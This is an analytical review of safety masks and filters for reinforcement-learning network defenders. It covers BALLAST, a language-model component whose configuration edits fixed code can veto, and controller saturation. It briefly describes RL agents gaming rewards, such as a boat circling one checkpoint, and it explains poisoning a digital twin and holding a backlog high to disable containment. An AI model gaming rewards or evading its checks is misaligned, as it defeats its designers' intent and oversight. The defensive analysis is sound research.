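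In one experiment, a simulated boat earned points for passing checkpoints clockwise. Without a mask, the agent learned to collect points by moving back and forth over a single checkpoint. With a mask that permitted each direction of movement only after certain checkpoints, it learned to complete laps. In another experiment, a robot served food and drinks at a party where children were not allowed alcohol. An agent that was rewarded for following the rules but had no mask broke them a median of 164.5 times, while the mask made violations impossible.

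### Attack signatures in the reward

A rule that depends on whether traffic is hostile needs a way to recognise attacks. In *A Security-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Framework for Software Defined Networks*, Mudgerikar, Bertino and colleagues (2021) tried to learn one from recorded traffic. Their system, Jarvis-SDN, divided a public traffic dataset into one-minute episodes, 20,177 malicious and 126,714 benign. Each second, an agent saw how many packets and bytes a user and a server had exchanged, and chose what share of the user's packets to drop. It gained reward for letting through benign traffic and lost reward for letting through malicious traffic. The action values it learned by deep Q-learning served as "attack signatures".

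A second agent then managed traffic rates on an emulated SDN. Its reward combined network performance $F$ with the signatures' score $D$:

$$R=(1-\delta)\,F+\delta\,D$$

The signatures therefore act as a soft constraint with weight $\delta$. Raising $\delta$ throttled attacks more strongly but also throttled more legitimate traffic.

Mudgerikar and colleagues compared their signatures with three ordinary classifiers. They left three types of attack out of the training data to test each method on unfamiliar attacks. In the table, the first two columns of figures give accuracy per one-second interval, and the last two give results for whole episodes with unfamiliar attacks and added noise.

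| Method | Known attacks | New attacks | Malicious episodes detected | Benign episodes wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 99.9% | 53.2% | 100% | 99.2% |
| Random forest | 99.9% | 53.4% | 100% | 99.2% |
| Deep neural network | 97.2% | 70.3% | 100% | 72.8% |
| Deep Q-network | 88.3% | 59.5% | 94% | 42.4% |

The two methods that were nearly perfect on known attacks flagged almost everything in the harder test. The deep Q-network did best on that test but still flagged 42 per cent of benign episodes. A hard mask that forbade ALLOW whenever these signatures indicated an attack would disrupt a large share of legitimate users. Rules learned this way depend on future attacks resembling the recorded ones, and attackers have a strong incentive to change their methods.

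### Learning to read the state

Sometimes the designer knows the rule, but the agent can't tell when it applies. For example, a designer can easily write the rule "Do not quarantine a device that is installing new firmware", but the counters on a switch don't record whether a device is installing firmware. *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Han, Dastani and Wang, 2026) presents a method that keeps the rules fixed and learns to infer from raw data the facts those rules depend on.

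The designer provides a list of yes-or-no facts, constraints on which facts can be true together, and a precondition for each action. The method then works as follows:

1. Before training, a program compiles the constraints into a circuit that gives every impossible combination of facts a probability of zero.
2. At each step, a neural network reads the raw state and sets the probabilities of the remaining combinations.
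3. The mask takes the most probable combination as true and blocks every action whose precondition it fails.
4. After the action, the agent receives a label showing whether the step broke a constraint. Training adjusts the network so that the preconditions of harmless actions become more probable and those of harmful actions less so.

The policy itself learns by PPO with the masked probabilities. Nobody has to label the individual facts, because one label per step is enough.

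The tests covered 16 puzzle tasks: Sudoku, placing queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another, colouring graphs, and Sudoku with images of handwritten digits. The largest image task had 125 actions, 125 facts and 782 constraint clauses. With the new method, between 0.1 and 6.1 per cent of training episodes contained a violation, depending on the task. With plain PPO, more than 98 per cent did on 14 of the 16 tasks. The new method also had the best or joint-best final score on every task.

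A further experiment shows why the preconditions help. After training on a single forbidden move, an agent that learned from penalties avoided only that move. The new method also reduced the probability of three related moves, because the same fact ruled them out.

This mask learns from violations, so unlike a computed shield, it can't prevent them from the start. Han, Dastani and Wang report that the violation rate was highest early in training, when the neural network couldn't yet read the state. In their puzzles, a mistake is visible at once, but on a computer network the harm from a bad quarantine may appear only minutes later and be hard to trace to its cause, so the labels would be less reliable. Han, Dastani and Wang also assume that the rules are correct, and leave unknown or mistaken constraints to future work.

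### Forecasting the effect of an address change

An intruder who wants to sabotage a plant first has to find the machines that control it. Moving target defence makes this harder by changing the machines' network addresses, so the intruder's map of the network goes out of date. In *BALLAST*, Mogollon-Gutierrez, Homaei and colleagues (2026) applied this defence to the Secure Water Treatment (SWaT) testbed, a small water-treatment plant built for research. They used recordings from the plant, an emulated software-defined network (SDN) and a simulator of the plant's physics, but did not test the system on physical equipment.

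Changing addresses as a defence can delay or lose control messages. This usually does no harm, but if it happens while a valve is moving, the valve can stay in the wrong position for a full control cycle of 500 milliseconds. That could cause the kind of damage the defence is meant to prevent.

A PPO agent decides how long to wait before the next address change (two to ten minutes) and whether to shuffle addresses across the whole network or only within each subnet. A random adjustment of up to 25 per cent makes the timing harder to predict. Seven machines use a pool of 32 addresses. The agent's reward is the entropy of the addresses (how unpredictable they are, in bits) minus a penalty if any packets are lost.

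Before each change, a "digital twin" forecasts the state of the plant over the next ten seconds. The twin is a neural network trained on five days of normal operation, with a penalty for forecasts in which water appears or disappears. The system then runs two tests on the proposed change. This is a safety filter because it checks an action that the policy has already sampled, although Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues call it an action mask.

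The first test uses the safe envelope, the range between the plant's alarm limits for two water levels and one acidity reading. The forecast must stay inside this range by two margins. The guard band, 20 per cent of the distance from the centre of the range to its edge, leaves room for the disturbance the change itself may cause. The error margin allows for the twin's forecast errors, and is set at the size they exceeded only 1 per cent of the time on data the twin had not trained on.

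| Reading | Safe envelope | Guard band | Error margin | Range the forecast must stay in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water level, stage 1 | 500–800 mm | 30 mm | 11.4 mm | 541–759 mm |
| Water level, stage 3 | 800–1,000 mm | 20 mm | 7.6 mm | 828–972 mm |
| Acidity (pH), stage 2 | 6.75–7.25 | 0.05 | 0.019 | 6.82–7.18 |

The forecast also has to be physically possible, given how fast the tanks can fill and drain. An impossible forecast suggests that the twin is faulty or that someone has tampered with its training data.

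The latency test rejects a change if the predicted time to decide on it and install the new rules exceeds 50 milliseconds, a tenth of the control cycle. In emulation, these steps took 21.9 milliseconds on average. The test assumes that a rule takes effect as soon as the switch confirms it. Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues cite measurements showing that three of six commercial switches confirmed rules too early, one by up to 400 milliseconds.

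If a change fails either test, the fallback is to keep the current addresses for another interval. This fallback is unusually good because it can't disturb the plant, and its only drawback is that it gives the intruder more time. The training program stores the action the policy sampled and subtracts 10 points for failing the envelope test or 5 for failing the latency test. Krasowski and colleagues recommend this combination of storing the sampled action and applying a penalty.

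When a change passes, the switches keep the old rules for about 16 milliseconds after adding the new ones, so that messages already on their way can arrive. Without this overlap, packet loss rose from 0.08 to 11.3 per cent.

### Fifty runs without a violation

Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues ran each defence 50 times for 30 simulated minutes. They counted a violation whenever a reading was outside its envelope for two consecutive one-second samples. Tracking error measures how far the plant strayed from its target settings.

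| Defence | Entropy (bits) | Violations in 50 runs | Tracking error | Packets lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No address changes | 0.0 | 0 | 0.042 | 0.00% |
| Changes at random intervals | 4.2 | 18 | 1.850 | 15.30% |
| Changes every 120 seconds | 2.8 | 4 | 0.580 | 3.20% |
| Changes when traffic looks abnormal | 2.1 | 1 | 0.120 | 1.50% |
| Q-learning with a table of values | 3.2 | 9 | 1.150 | 7.80% |
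| Deep-Shield (deep reinforcement learning) | 4.0 | 6 | 1.020 | 6.40% |
| Adaptive Path (reroutes traffic) | 2.7 | 1 | 0.280 | 1.10% |
| RL-MTD (similar agent, no twin) | 3.9 | 5 | 0.920 | 5.90% |
| BALLAST | 3.5 | 0 | 0.048 | 0.08% |

BALLAST disturbed the plant hardly more than making no changes at all. Its record of no violations is weaker evidence than it looks, however. If each run has a probability $p$ of containing a violation, the probability of 50 clean runs is $(1-p)^{50}$. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of $p$ at which such a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

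$$(1-p)^{50}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/50}\approx 0.058$$

The true rate could therefore be as high as 5.8 per cent per half-hour run. At that rate, continuous operation would have almost three half-hours with a violation every day. Lowering the bound to 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 runs without a violation. Even then, the bound would apply only to conditions like those in the simulator.

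The comparison with RL-MTD is also less certain than it appears in the table. RL-MTD had a violation in five of its 50 runs, and if the two systems were equally safe, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 5.6 per cent of the time. The difference in tracking error is far too large to be due to chance.

In the security test, an intruder sent 3,600 probes over 30 minutes. With fixed addresses, the intruder found all seven machines in 12 seconds and kept probing them, so 99.5 per cent of the probes reached a machine. BALLAST cut this to 14.8 per cent. The reduction did not come from the twin, since RL-MTD reached 12.4 per cent without one. Both systems also slow down and then block sources that probe unused addresses. The twin makes address changes safer but slightly weakens security, because each change it rejects leaves the intruder's map valid for longer. Changing addresses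 also does not stop an intruder who already knows a machine's real address.

Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues estimate that the trained agent has about 10 per cent of its proposals rejected. They infer this from the reward, which levelled off at 2.1 points per step when an agent with no rejections would have earned 3.5. If every rejection costs 10 points and the reward for that step, the rejection rate $r$ satisfies

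$$3.5\,(1-r)-10\,r=2.1$$

which gives 10.4 per cent. If all the rejections came from the latency test, which costs only 5 points, the same calculation would give 16.5 per cent. A direct count would settle the matter.

The safety comes from the filter, not the agent's training. Without the filter, the same agent caused eight violations, more than RL-MTD, even though it could still see a summary of the twin's forecast. But the filter may not need a forecast. An address change disturbs the network for tens of milliseconds, while water levels take minutes to change. A rule that checks whether the current readings are near the middle of their ranges might work just as well, though Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test one.

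A forecast also becomes less reliable as equipment wears out. When the twin's model of a pump was 10 per cent off, BALLAST had one violation in 50 runs. With several errors combined, it had five, as many as RL-MTD. The filter also rejected more changes, so the plant lost some of its protection against intruders with no obvious sign of trouble.

### Attacks on the twin and on the SDN controller

The twin needs regular retraining on the plant's own records, which gives an attacker a way to influence it. Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues assume that the attacker can falsify up to 10 per cent of those records but can't alter the SDN controller's software or the finished twin. The attacker wants the twin to approve an address change that pushes the plant out of its safe envelope.

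As a defence, a separate monitor checks whether the water adds up. It compares the change in a tank's volume with the flow that the valve and pump should produce, and tolerates a gap of up to 0.35 cubic metres per hour. BALLAST combines this with a comparison between the twin and the sensors:

- If the twin and the sensors agree but the water doesn't add up, someone has probably falsified the sensor data and the twin has learned from it.
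- If the water adds up but the twin has moved away from the sensors within the past hour, the twin itself is probably wrong. A slower divergence suggests worn equipment.

In either case, the system keeps the current addresses and alerts an operator. These cross-checks reduced the success rate of poisoning from 78.5 to 12.1 per cent. A success rate from the reported 100 trials would be a whole percentage, so these figures must involve further averaging.

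The test excludes a coordinated attack, in which someone who knows the water-balance equation falsifies the sensor readings and command records together so that they still satisfy it. Neither cross-check would detect this. Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues consider it out of scope because it requires full access to both the plant's records and its control logic. But their attacker can already falsify some of the records and inject network traffic, so the excluded attack is a stronger version of the one they tested.

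BALLAST was also tested against an attempt to flood the SDN controller. More than 10,000 PacketIn messages per second saturate the controller and make address changes miss their deadline. BALLAST limits each source to 1,000 messages per second and temporarily blocks persistent offenders, which reduced the attack's success rate from 89.2 to 18.7 per cent. Because this does not cap the total, eleven sources that each stayed just under the limit could still saturate the controller.

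## Masks that tighten as the SDN controller fills up

An attacker who floods the SDN controller can delay a defence such as BALLAST. In the six-action defender that Jamshidi and colleagues built, a flood can also make DROP_FLOW and QUARANTINE unavailable to the agent. When the backlog is high, their rules block the actions that need the most work from the controller, which are also the actions that contain an attack most firmly.

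### How the backlog grows

The PPO agents at the switches learn independently, but they all depend on the same SDN controller. If switch $i$ sends $\rho_i$ PacketIn messages in a step and the SDN controller can process $\mu$ requests, the backlog $d$ changes as follows:

$$d^{t+1}=\max\Big(0,\;d^t+\sum_{i=1}^{N}\rho_i^t-\mu\Big)$$

After a short burst, the backlog shrinks by itself. If arrivals stay above $\mu$ on average, it keeps growing.

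Jamshidi and colleagues define the backlog as including requests for new rules, but this equation adds only PacketIn messages. The cost of rules appears in a separate equation for the queue of packets at each switch:

$$q_i^{t+1}=\max\big(0,\;q_i^t+\lambda_i(a)-\mu_i(a)+\kappa(a)\log(1+d^t)\big)$$

Here $\lambda_i(a)$ is the traffic that still arrives after action $a$, and $\mu_i(a)$ is the traffic the switch can forward. The coefficient $\kappa(a)$ measures how much the action depends on the SDN controller, from 0 for ALLOW to 0.90 for QUARANTINE. With 41 requests waiting, the last term adds 3.4 units to the queue for QUARANTINE, 2.4 for DROP_FLOW, 1.3 for RATE_LIMIT and nothing for ALLOW.

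The model probably understates the harm of a large backlog. Doubling the backlog from 41 to 82 raises the last term by only 18 per cent, but a request at the back of the queue would wait about twice as long. The model also adds no delay for ALLOW, even though the first packet of an unfamiliar flow has to wait for the SDN controller.

### How little traffic causes an overload

Researchers have measured this overload, called control-plane saturation, for more than a decade. In *Defending SDN against packet injection attacks using deep learning*, Phu, Li and colleagues (2023) flooded an emulated network with packets that matched no rule. In *FloodGuard*, Wang, Xu and Gu (2015) measured how much bandwidth such a flood left for two ordinary machines, first in emulation, then on a small hardware switch. In *Elastically Augmenting the Control-path Throughput in SDN*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2023)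 tested commercial switches in a laboratory.

| Test | Rate per second | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Phu and colleagues, emulation | 600 PacketIn messages | SDN controller stops responding in real time |
| Wang and colleagues, emulation | 130 attack packets | Bandwidth halves |
| Wang and colleagues, emulation | 500 attack packets | Network stops working |
| Wang and colleagues, hardware | 150 attack packets | Bandwidth halves |
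| Wang and colleagues, hardware | 1,000 attack packets | Switch almost stops working |
| Dai and colleagues, hardware | More than 1,300 new rules | Switch loses over 90% of data packets |

The limits vary with the equipment. In an earlier experiment with the same network layout as Phu and colleagues', the SDN controller's limit was 1,600 messages per second. All these rates are far below what the links can carry. Dai and colleagues' heaviest attack sent 3,800 new flows per second, which even with the largest packets would amount to only 45.6 Mbit/s, on ports rated at 1 or 10 Gbit/s. Having several SDN controllers doesn't remove the problem. *Proactive DDoS Detection and Mitigation in Decentralized Software-Defined Networking via Port-Level Monitoring* (2025) reports that an unmitigated flood of 40,000 packets per second drove up PacketIn messages and processor use in a network with more than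 one controller.

The last row of the table covers new rules, which an aggressive defence also produces. The switch in that test could accept only 200 new rules per second without losing any.

Dai and colleagues also found that the bottleneck was sometimes the switch rather than the SDN controller. On the switch they examined most closely, the software that writes PacketIn messages ran on a weak processor and failed before the controller did. The controller's backlog could then look healthy while new connections failed, so a mask based on the backlog would not tighten.

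Even where the SDN controller is the bottleneck, a controller with more total capacity can keep new connections waiting longer. Chakkour, Biswas and Gudla (2026), in *Resource versus Responsiveness*, ran the same address-changing defence on three SDN controllers, in a network of 500 hosts and 19 switches. The defence gave each host a new address every minute. Ryu set up more flows per second in total than ONOS or OpenDaylight, but its round trip for new connections averaged 16 milliseconds, compared with less than 0.2 milliseconds on the other two. Ryu does all its work on a single thread, while the others use several, so new connections on Ryu had to wait behind the address changes, and a few failed.

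A backlog threshold that suits one SDN controller may be wrong for another. Jamshidi and colleagues list Ryu, ONOS and Floodlight for their emulation but don't say which one produced their results.

### A blocked drop at a backlog of 41

Jamshidi and colleagues describe one step of a test run. Legitimate devices were sending a synchronised burst of traffic while an attacker was guessing passwords. The backlog had reached 41, and the rules had blocked controller-heavy actions six times in the last 20 steps. The agent sampled DROP_FLOW at a switch that served industrial devices and whose rule table was under heavy pressure, and the safety filter replaced it with RATE_LIMIT. PacketIn messages fell from 318 to 247 per second, the backlog from 41 to 39, and the 95th-percentile round-trip time from 78.1 to 77.6 milliseconds.

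This confirms that the filter works as designed, but it doesn't show that blocking DROP_FLOW was the better choice, because nobody reran the step with that action. Dropping the flow might have reduced PacketIn messages further.

The figures are also hard to reconcile with the backlog equation. The SDN controller in this run processed seven jobs per second. If each PacketIn message were one job, the backlog would have grown by about 240 to 310 jobs per second instead of shrinking. One job must therefore cover many messages, or the emulator must discard most messages before they join the queue. Clearing 41 jobs at seven per second would take almost six seconds, but the average delay for a new rule was 168 milliseconds. If new rules take effect that quickly at a backlog of 41, there is less reason to block them.

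### A language model proposes, and fixed code tests

All the switches share a configuration that limits their actions. It contains the mask, the thresholds at which restrictions apply, the weights in the reward, and extra constraints such as caps on how fast the SDN controller installs new rules. At long intervals, a language model proposes changes to this configuration. The model never chooses an action for a switch and cannot alter the agents' neural networks.

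Jamshidi and colleagues use GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, in four roles with different instructions:

1. A program summarises recent events, including delays, backlog, lost PacketIn messages, missed attacks and false alarms. The model receives no packet contents.
2. The Critic looks for recurring problems, such as too many rule changes during an overload.
3. The Compiler turns the Critic's suggestions into an edit in a fixed format. Code then checks the format, removes duplicates and keeps every threshold within a permitted range.
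4. The Red-Team designs attack scenarios, and the emulator runs the current and the edited configurations through them.
5. Fixed code checks the results, and the Judge approves or rejects the edit.

A separate memory keeps a record of every proposal and its test results.

The code first applies hard safety checks, for example on the SDN controller's capacity. It then compares the two configurations and accepts the edit only if

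$$\Delta F_1\ge-\epsilon_{F_1},\qquad \Delta \text{RTT}_{95}\le\epsilon_{\text{rtt}},\qquad \Delta D_{\text{ctrl}}\le\epsilon_{\text{ctrl}}$$

The first measure, macro-F1, scores detection from 0 to 1, and both missed attacks and false alarms lower it. The others are the 95th-percentile round-trip time and the SDN controller's backlog. The $\epsilon$ values are small tolerances. If the model is unavailable, its output is malformed, or an edit fails a check, the old configuration stays in place, so the Judge can veto an edit but can't force one through.

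In the run described above, the model proposed blocking controller-heavy actions whenever the backlog exceeded 40 and pressure on the rule table exceeded 0.75. It also proposed a larger penalty for loading the SDN controller. Both changes passed the tests.

In the evaluation, the system accepted 11 of 25 edits. Seven of the 14 rejected edits broke a hard safety rule, so the checks were necessary, although newer models might make fewer such mistakes. On average, accepted edits raised macro-F1 by 0.006 and round-trip time by 0.12 milliseconds, while rejected edits lowered macro-F1 by 0.028 and raised round-trip time by 2.14 milliseconds. Jamshidi and colleagues report that these differences are statistically significant, but the acceptance tests select edits by these same measures, so a difference is expected.

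Because each edit is compared with the current configuration, not the original one, a series of edits could each make the system slightly worse and still stay within the tolerances. The accepted edits did not make the system worse on average, but a final comparison with the original configuration would rule out a cumulative decline. Jamshidi and colleagues leave for future work a comparison with simpler ways of proposing edits. A program that tried a few thresholds in turn might have found the edit in the example without a language model.

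### What the mask itself contributed

The evaluation used two more attack patterns besides the saturation, low-and-slow and mimicry attacks mentioned earlier. Burst-and-idle attacks alternate floods with pauses and exploit the delay before new rules take effect. Correlated attacks hit several switches at once to overload the SDN controller they share. All five patterns ranged in intensity from mild attacks that kept the controller less than 60 per cent busy to attacks that left it with almost as many requests as it could process. The table shows the main results.

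| Measure | Change | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes with catastrophic overload | 11.6% to 2.3% | Before and after the edits |
| Peak backlog | −42.7% | Not specified |
| Load on the SDN controller | −27.3% | Effect of accepted edits |
| Disruption of legitimate traffic | −5.9% | Effect of accepted edits |
| Macro-F1 of the worst agent | +4.3% | Effect of accepted edits |
| Average macro-F1 | +9.1% | PPO without constraints |
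| Average macro-F1 | 0.773 to 0.785 | "PPO-only" |

The last two rows don't match. A rise from 0.773 to 0.785 is a gain of 1.6 per cent, while a 9.1 per cent gain ending at 0.785 would have started at about 0.720. The 9.1 per cent figure appears only in the abstract, and the smaller gain is reported in the body of the paper with a statistical test. The two comparisons may use different baselines. Jamshidi and colleagues say they also tested PPO with constraints but without the language model, and "PPO-only" might refer to that version. If so, the constraints would account for most of the improvement, but they don't say this. The smaller gain is safer to cite.

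None of these results isolates the effect of the mask. The full system differs from plain PPO in its mask, its thresholds, its reward weights and its limits on new rules, and an edit can change all four. The fall in overloads from 11.6 to 2.3 per cent reflects the edits together, and perhaps some ordinary learning too, because the published algorithm keeps training the agents between edits. Results for constrained PPO without the language model would separate the effect of the constraints from that of the edits, but Jamshidi and colleagues don't report any. Isolating the mask's effect would take a further test that changed only the admissible set.

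The number of episodes behind the overload figures is also missing. The smallest number that fits both percentages is 43, with five overloads before the edits and one after. With so few episodes, a difference at least that large in either direction would occur by chance about one time in five. The same percentages from several hundred episodes would be much stronger evidence.

### How blocking an action moves the load

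An invented example shows why the allowed substitute matters. Suppose an SDN controller can process 100 requests per interval. Normal traffic brings 70 and an attack brings 45, so the backlog grows by 15 per interval. It has now reached 45, and the agent can respond in one of three ways:

- DROP_FLOW costs 60 requests and stops the attack from the next interval.
- RATE_LIMIT costs 10 requests and cuts the attack to 22 from the next interval.
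- ALLOW costs nothing and leaves the attack at 45.

| Intervals since the decision | Backlog with DROP_FLOW | Backlog with RATE_LIMIT | Backlog with ALLOW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| 1 | 120 | 70 | 60 |
| 2 | 90 | 62 | 75 |
| 3 | 60 | 54 | 90 |
| 5 | 0 | 38 | 120 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 195 |

The drop raises the backlog to 120, but the backlog then clears in four intervals. A designer who saw only the first interval would mask the drop. That works well if RATE_LIMIT is still available, because the backlog peaks at 70 and then falls by 8 per interval. But if the mask leaves only ALLOW, the backlog still reaches 120 after five intervals and keeps growing.

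Let $n$ be the normal load, $a$ the attack, $c$ the cost of the response and $a'$ the part of the attack that remains afterwards. The backlog after the first interval and its change in each later one are

$$d_1=d_0+n+a+c-\mu,\qquad \Delta d=n+a'-\mu$$

The backlog falls only if $a'<\mu-n$, and here $\mu-n$ is 30 requests. RATE_LIMIT meets this condition because it lets through 22 of the attacker's 45 requests. But if it always let through about half of the attack, an attacker who sent 70 requests would get 35 through, and the backlog would grow by 5 per interval.

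Whether ALLOW is a reasonable response depends on how long the attack lasts. If it stopped after two intervals, the backlog would peak at 75 with ALLOW, compared with 120 with DROP_FLOW. Masking DROP_FLOW is sensible during a short burst of legitimate traffic, but it leads to a higher peak during an attack that lasts more than five intervals, and the attacker controls the duration.

Postponing the drop raises the peak backlog. Dropping at the start of the attack, when there was no backlog, would have produced a peak of 75. If the mask left only ALLOW for ten intervals and an operator then permitted the drop, the backlog would peak at 270 and take nine intervals to clear.

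### An attacker who keeps containment switched off

In the example, a mask that blocks DROP_FLOW when the backlog exceeds 40 takes effect after three intervals of attack. The attacker can then reduce the attack from 45 requests to 30 and keep the backlog constant. If the mask leaves only ALLOW available, DROP_FLOW stays blocked for as long as the attack lasts. The attacker can therefore disable containment just by sending enough traffic to raise the backlog.

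This is an inference from the rules. Jamshidi and colleagues tested saturation attacks but report no test in which an attacker tried to hold the backlog above the threshold. Their system may resist such an attack as long as RATE_LIMIT is available, as it was at a backlog of 41, but their rules may block RATE_LIMIT too, which would leave only actions that forward the traffic in full.

Their model of the attacker's goal makes this attack attractive:

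$$\max\;\sum_t\big(\lambda_1 D_t-\lambda_2\,\mathbb{1}[\text{detected}]_t\big)$$

$D_t$ is the disruption at step $t$, including the SDN controller's saturation. The second term penalizes detection, which Jamshidi and colleagues associate with containment, such as repeated use of DROP_FLOW, QUARANTINE or RATE_LIMIT. An overload that blocks all three actions raises the first term and removes much of the second.

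The attacker can judge the backlog from how long new connections take. Chakkour and colleagues found that this delay can rise about a hundredfold when a single-threaded SDN controller is busy. The attacker would learn much less from round-trip times within established connections, because the switch already has rules for them. This may also be why the round-trip times that Jamshidi and colleagues report were so stable, with 80 per cent between 76.0 and 78.6 milliseconds.

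An attacker could also influence the edits by repeatedly causing overloads. In the published example, the model responded to an overload by blocking containment more often, so repeated overloads would give it more evidence for tighter masks. The macro-F1 test should reject an edit that makes the defender miss many more attacks, but only if the test scenarios include an attack like the real one. Jamshidi and colleagues acknowledge that hostile traffic can skew the summaries and so affect the proposed edits.

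The simplest way to make the attack harder is to guarantee a substitute that doesn't depend on the SDN controller, such as a rate limit that the switch already stores and can activate by itself. The mask could also compare the forecast effects of all the available actions, as in the table above, instead of applying a fixed threshold to the current backlog. In the example, it would then permit the drop whenever the SDN controller had room for 120 waiting requests.

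Dai and colleagues tested a third option, giving each switch port its own queue at the SDN controller and serving the queues in turn. One port received 30 new ordinary flows per second, and another received the attack. The SDN controller could install rules for 70 flows per second, so each of the two ports was guaranteed at least 35, and every ordinary flow got through however fast the attacker sent. A mask could likewise use a separate backlog for each port, so that a flood at one port would not remove the defender's actions at the others. Nobody has tested this with a learned defender, and it would help less against an attack spread over many ports.

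### Where the displaced load goes

When a mask reduces the SDN controller's work, the attack traffic builds up first at the switch. Traffic that the agent can't drop or redirect fills the switch's queue and competes with legitimate packets for the outgoing link. MIRROR makes this worse because the switch has to send every packet twice.

*LineSwitch* (Ambrosin, Conti and colleagues, 2015) describes an earlier defence, AVANT-GUARD, that moved load in this way. To protect the SDN controller, the switch itself answered requests to open a connection and reported only the clients that completed the opening exchange. This stopped floods from false addresses. However, the switch had to keep a record of every completed connection, so an attacker who opened enough real ones could fill its memory and stop it from serving anyone else. The switch could also relay at most 64,512 connections to any one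 service. The paper's replacement, also called LineSwitch, has the switch answer connection requests itself less often and temporarily blocks suspicious sources.

The switch's rule table is another possible bottleneck. Phu and colleagues put the capacity of a typical switch at about 55,000 rules. Dropping malicious flows individually takes one rule per flow, but so does allowing them if the SDN controller installs a forwarding rule for each. A mask that leaves only ALLOW can therefore still fill the table. Once the table is full, the SDN controller has to delete rules to make room, and *Fingerprinting Software-defined Networks* (2015) points out that some of the deleted rules will belong to active connections. The SDN controller then has to reinstall those rules, which adds load to the component the mask was meant to protect.

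Much of the harm from such restrictions falls on legitimate users. Wang and colleagues considered protecting the SDN controller by dropping every packet that matched no rule, but rejected the idea because it would also cut off new legitimate connections. Their system instead stores these packets temporarily and forwards them at a limited rate, rotating among protocols. During a flood, the first packet of a new connection took 157 milliseconds, compared with 130 without an attack.

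In the experiments by Jamshidi and colleagues, disruption, which they define as the share of legitimate traffic that mitigation affects, averaged 28.9 (presumably per cent). It was higher in episodes with better detection, rising from 26.9 in the group with the lowest macro-F1 to 30.0 in the group with the highest. The number of rule changes also rose, from 153 to 175.

Moving load is sometimes harmless. Dai and colleagues' system, Scotch, deliberately moves load by sending new flows to a pool of software switches when a hardware switch becomes overloaded. The software switches run on ordinary servers and can exchange far more messages with the SDN controller than the hardware switch can. The detour raised the average delay from 17 to 113 microseconds, which hardly any user would notice. The approach worked because the software switches had spare capacity and an operator could add more of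 them.

Security analysts are much harder to add at short notice. ALERT and MIRROR put little load on the SDN controller, so they usually remain available when a mask blocks stronger actions, but both create work for people or monitoring systems. In the earlier example with six actions, blocking DROP_FLOW and QUARANTINE raised the combined probability of ALERT and MIRROR from 13 to 27 per cent. An overload could therefore double the number of cases to review just when the automatic defence is weakest. Jamshidi and colleagues did not measure analysts' workload. Their rule for accepting edits does not check workload, or check disruption directly, so an edit could pass even if it reduced the backlog by shifting work to analysts or delays to users.

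## Dangerous actions that a mask still permits

A mask can work as designed and still permit an action that harms the network. The table groups these cases by cause.

| Why the mask permits the harm | Remedy | What the remedy assumes |
|---|---|---|
| No rule covers the harm | Exemptions or guaranteed minimum rates | The operator can recognise legitimate traffic |
| Each step is safe but the sequence is not | Look-ahead | The model of the network still holds during an attack |
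| Several agents pass separate checks | A joint check, or a share of the capacity for each agent | Agents can communicate in time, or their shares are large enough to use |
| The rules block every action, or the fallback does harm | A verified fallback | The fallback still works in an overloaded network |
| No rule requires a response | Required actions | Alarms are reliable and a response is available |

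### Harms that no rule covers

The limits on the six-action defender protect the SDN controller and the switches' rule tables, but none of them is based on how many legitimate users an action affects.

Suppose RATE_LIMIT caps a group of packets at 20 Mbit/s (the numbers are invented). The group contains 15 Mbit/s of legitimate traffic and 45 Mbit/s of attack traffic, and the meter can't distinguish them. If it discards the same proportion of each, legitimate users get only 5 of their 15 Mbit/s. If the attacker sends 85 Mbit/s instead, they get only 3. The action still passes every check, because the SDN controller and the rule table have ample spare capacity.

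Rerouting can do similar damage. *(Self) Driving Under the Influence* (Meier, Holterbach and colleagues, 2019) studied Blink, a system that monitors a sample of 64 flows per destination and reroutes the traffic if half of them show signs of a failed path. In an emulated network with 2,000 legitimate flows and 105 malicious ones, the malicious flows made up half of the sample after about 200 seconds, which is enough to trigger a reroute. The designer of a mask would have no reason to block that reroute, since avoiding a failed path is a normal action.

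Meier and colleagues proposed an outside supervisor that restricts such a system to decisions that are plausible under a model of normal behaviour. They left open how to build the model and which decisions the system could take without waiting for the supervisor. Waiting would take away the speed that makes the system useful.

*Safeguard* (Lyu, Yu and Catudal, 2026) describes a small version of this idea, built to show that attack patterns can cause an automated SDN defence to block legitimate traffic, and that simple rules can prevent it. The testbed ran on CloudLab, a cloud platform for research, and had four hosts, one virtual switch and an SDN controller. Two hosts attacked a third, while the fourth made ordinary connections to it.

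The team had planned to use a machine-learning detector but couldn't get a published one to work, so they wrote three deliberately strict rules instead. These flagged any host that sent a rapid series of connection requests, contacted more than three ports, or contacted more than two addresses, and the SDN controller then blocked that host. The added limit, which they call a safeguard rule, exempts any host that has connected to one known-good port on the server.

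The reported result covers only one legitimate host, which the defence blocked when there was no exemption and left alone when there was one. Lyu and colleagues did not measure false-alarm rates, delays or how many attacks the exemption let through. They also tuned the detector to overreact, so the test gives little evidence about what an attacker could provoke in a realistic system. The defence did not use reinforcement learning.

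The exemption also covers everything the host sends, so a compromised machine that uses the trusted service would escape detection. Lyu and colleagues suggest requiring a certificate or ticket. That would confirm the machine's identity, but not that its traffic is harmless.

### Safe steps that add up to harm

Suppose a switch's rule table has 400 free entries during a busy period. New connections use 10 entries per step, and each DROP_FLOW action uses another 50 for 20 steps. The agent proposes a drop at every step, and a check compares the free space with the expected demand. The table below shows how the result changes with the number of steps ahead that the check covers.

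| The check requires enough room for | Drops permitted | Steps with no room for new connections |
|---|---|---|
| This step | 6 | 10 |
| This step and the next five | 5 | 5 |
| Every step until the first drop's rules expire | 4 | 0 |

The sixth drop leaves 40 places free, but new connections use those up in four steps, and the table then stays full for ten steps. A five-step look-ahead still permits one drop too many, because the rules last much longer than five steps. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) makes the same point about some earlier shields for teams of agents, which do not guarantee lasting safety because they look only a fixed number of steps ahead.

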